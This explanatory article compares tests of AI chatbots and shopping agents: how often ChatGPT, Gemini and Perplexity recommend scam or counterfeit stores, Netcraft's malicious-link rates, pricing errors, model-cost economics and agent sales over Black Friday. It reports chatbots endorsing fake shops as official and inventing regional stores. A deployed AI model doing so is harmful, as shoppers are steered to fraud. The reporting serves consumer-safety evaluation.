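Podqi tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity as finished services with their own search, which is closer to what customers use. Perplexity is an AI search company that was not among the vendors in the No Hacks test. In September 2026, Podqi asked the chatbots the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

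Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. It counted an answer as risky if it showed an abandoned web address, a seller of suspected counterfeits or a shop that impersonated a brand. An abandoned address is harmless until a scammer buys it, but Antipov (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the chatbot's old answer could then lead people to a working fake store.

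Risky stores appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Across all three chatbots, 57% of the risky answers recommended the store, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the customer against it. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky store in about one in 20 answers.

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers, the highest rate of the three. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, Gemini and Perplexity together warned customers in about 3% of their risky answers. Excluding answers with warnings doesn't change the ranking. ChatGPT still showed a risky store in about 6% of its answers, more than Gemini's total.

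Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky answers 16% of the time. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that had none. In one answer, Perplexity presented a fake Stüssy shop as the official one and called it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". A stronger model might have detected the wrong address, but keeping the site out of the search results would have prevented the mistake with any model.

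Podqi sells software that looks for counterfeit listings and fake websites for brands and automates their removal, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. It gains when brands worry about fakes, so it has an interest in a high total, but it has no obvious reason to favour Gemini over Perplexity. Its definition of "risky" is broad. Focal News reports a still broader count, in which more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site.

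Perplexity also did worst in a test by the security company Netcraft, which used different questions. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* covers 2,905 answers to questions such as how to reach a brand's account page. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers but made up only 0.28% of the 20,706 links, because a typical answer contained about seven links. A chatbot that shows more links has more chances to include a malicious one. At Netcraft's average rate, an answer with seven links would have about a 2% chance of containing a malicious link, and one with 14 links about 4%. Perplexity may have done badly in both tests partly because it cites more sites. The share of each model's links that were risky would show whether this was a factor.

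### Why the vendor rankings disagree

A third test almost reverses Podqi's order. In September 2026, the startup Product.ai asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity each of 220 shopping questions five times. Product.ai's business is checking product claims against evidence, so it too benefits from finding errors. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports how often each service made a costly error. The table compares the paid versions' rates with results from the other two tests.

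| Test and measure | Gemini | ChatGPT or OpenAI model | Claude | Perplexity | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa: runs passed (higher is better) | 82% | 64% | 76% | – | 82% |
| Podqi: answers with a risky store (lower is better) | 4% | 8% | – | 15% | – |
| Product.ai: costly errors, paid version (lower is better) | 54% | 17% | 21% | 14% | – |

Gemini shared first place in Visa's test and came first in Podqi's, but it was last in Product.ai's, where Perplexity did best. These results are compatible because Visa scored a conversation that ended in a decision, Podqi scored the safety of the shops in an answer, and Product.ai scored the accuracy of facts about products. A chatbot can send a customer to the real Birkenstock site and still get the price of the sandals wrong. Visa's result for Gemini also excludes the search system that probably contributed much to its result in Podqi's test.

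The tests also differ in their timing and in the versions they covered. The share of risky answers in Podqi's test fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a month. That drop is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, so a ranking of services can go out of date within weeks.

Product.ai's price results are the most relevant to fake deals. Of the 913 prices it could verify, 85% matched the current listing, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. An agent with the wrong price for a laptop may reject a real bargain or accept an inflated price, even if its reasoning is sound. None of the three tests measured how often a service accepts a false "was" price at a genuine shop.

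### Which tier does the shopping

The tests of finished services reveal little about the models inside them, because Podqi's results identify the chatbots only by product name and Product.ai's distinguish only between free and paid versions. Claude's rate of costly errors was 44% in the free version and 21% in the paid one, while Gemini's was 56% and 54%. The paid version of Claude may have used a higher-tier model, but it may also have searched more or reasoned for longer.

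In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Laura Kankaala, head of threat intelligence at F-Secure, describes building a trial shopping agent on Claude Haiku instead of Opus or Fable because she expects companies to choose cheap models. She considers the newer, more expensive models more reliable and secure, but suspects that companies will cut costs and rely on written instructions to make up for a weaker model. She cites no company that has done this.

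The economics give it some support. By the earlier estimate, a shopping task costs 10 cents on Opus 5.5 and a quarter of a cent on Haiku 5.5. Suppose a company earns a 2% fee on a $75 purchase, or $1.50. If one task in ten ends in a sale, Opus costs $1 per sale and the company still makes money. If only one in 100 does, the company loses money with Opus, which costs $10 per sale, but not with Haiku, which costs 25 cents. Meta faces this problem with Muse, which is free to use. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta hopes to cover the running costs with transaction fees. Meta therefore has an interest in customers buying something, much as the flight-booking site had an interest in its sponsors' tickets.

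A company could reduce the cost by using a small model to search and a large one only for the final choice. It might also pay for a better model if it had to refund bad purchases, but Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent buys something it shouldn't.

Many agents that already spend money may not run on any model Manic tested. In October 2026, about 200 agents could pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payment processor Stripe. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, names Muse, Grok Bot and an agent from the startup Instinct among them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet use Link for purchases by agents. The smaller companies behind these agents may rent models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but their customers can't tell from the product's name which model or tier they are getting.

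### Sales over the Black Friday weekend

Agents placed about $20 million in orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. The $20 million excludes agents' orders through other payment companies.

Use was growing quickly from this low base. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents spent 95% more through Stripe on Black Friday than on the Friday before and made 71% more purchases, so the average purchase was about 14% larger. A third of the people who shopped with an agent that day had never done so before, and some purchases exceeded $10,000.

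Most people probably use AI to find products and then pay for them themselves. CBS News writes of millions of Americans who ask AI agents to make purchases, but if even one million had done so through Stripe that weekend, they would have spent an average of $20 each. In Visa's survey, published in September, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted one to handle a payment. For most customers, the immediate risk is therefore that a chatbot recommends a bad shop or repeats a false discount, which they still have a chance to notice before they pay.
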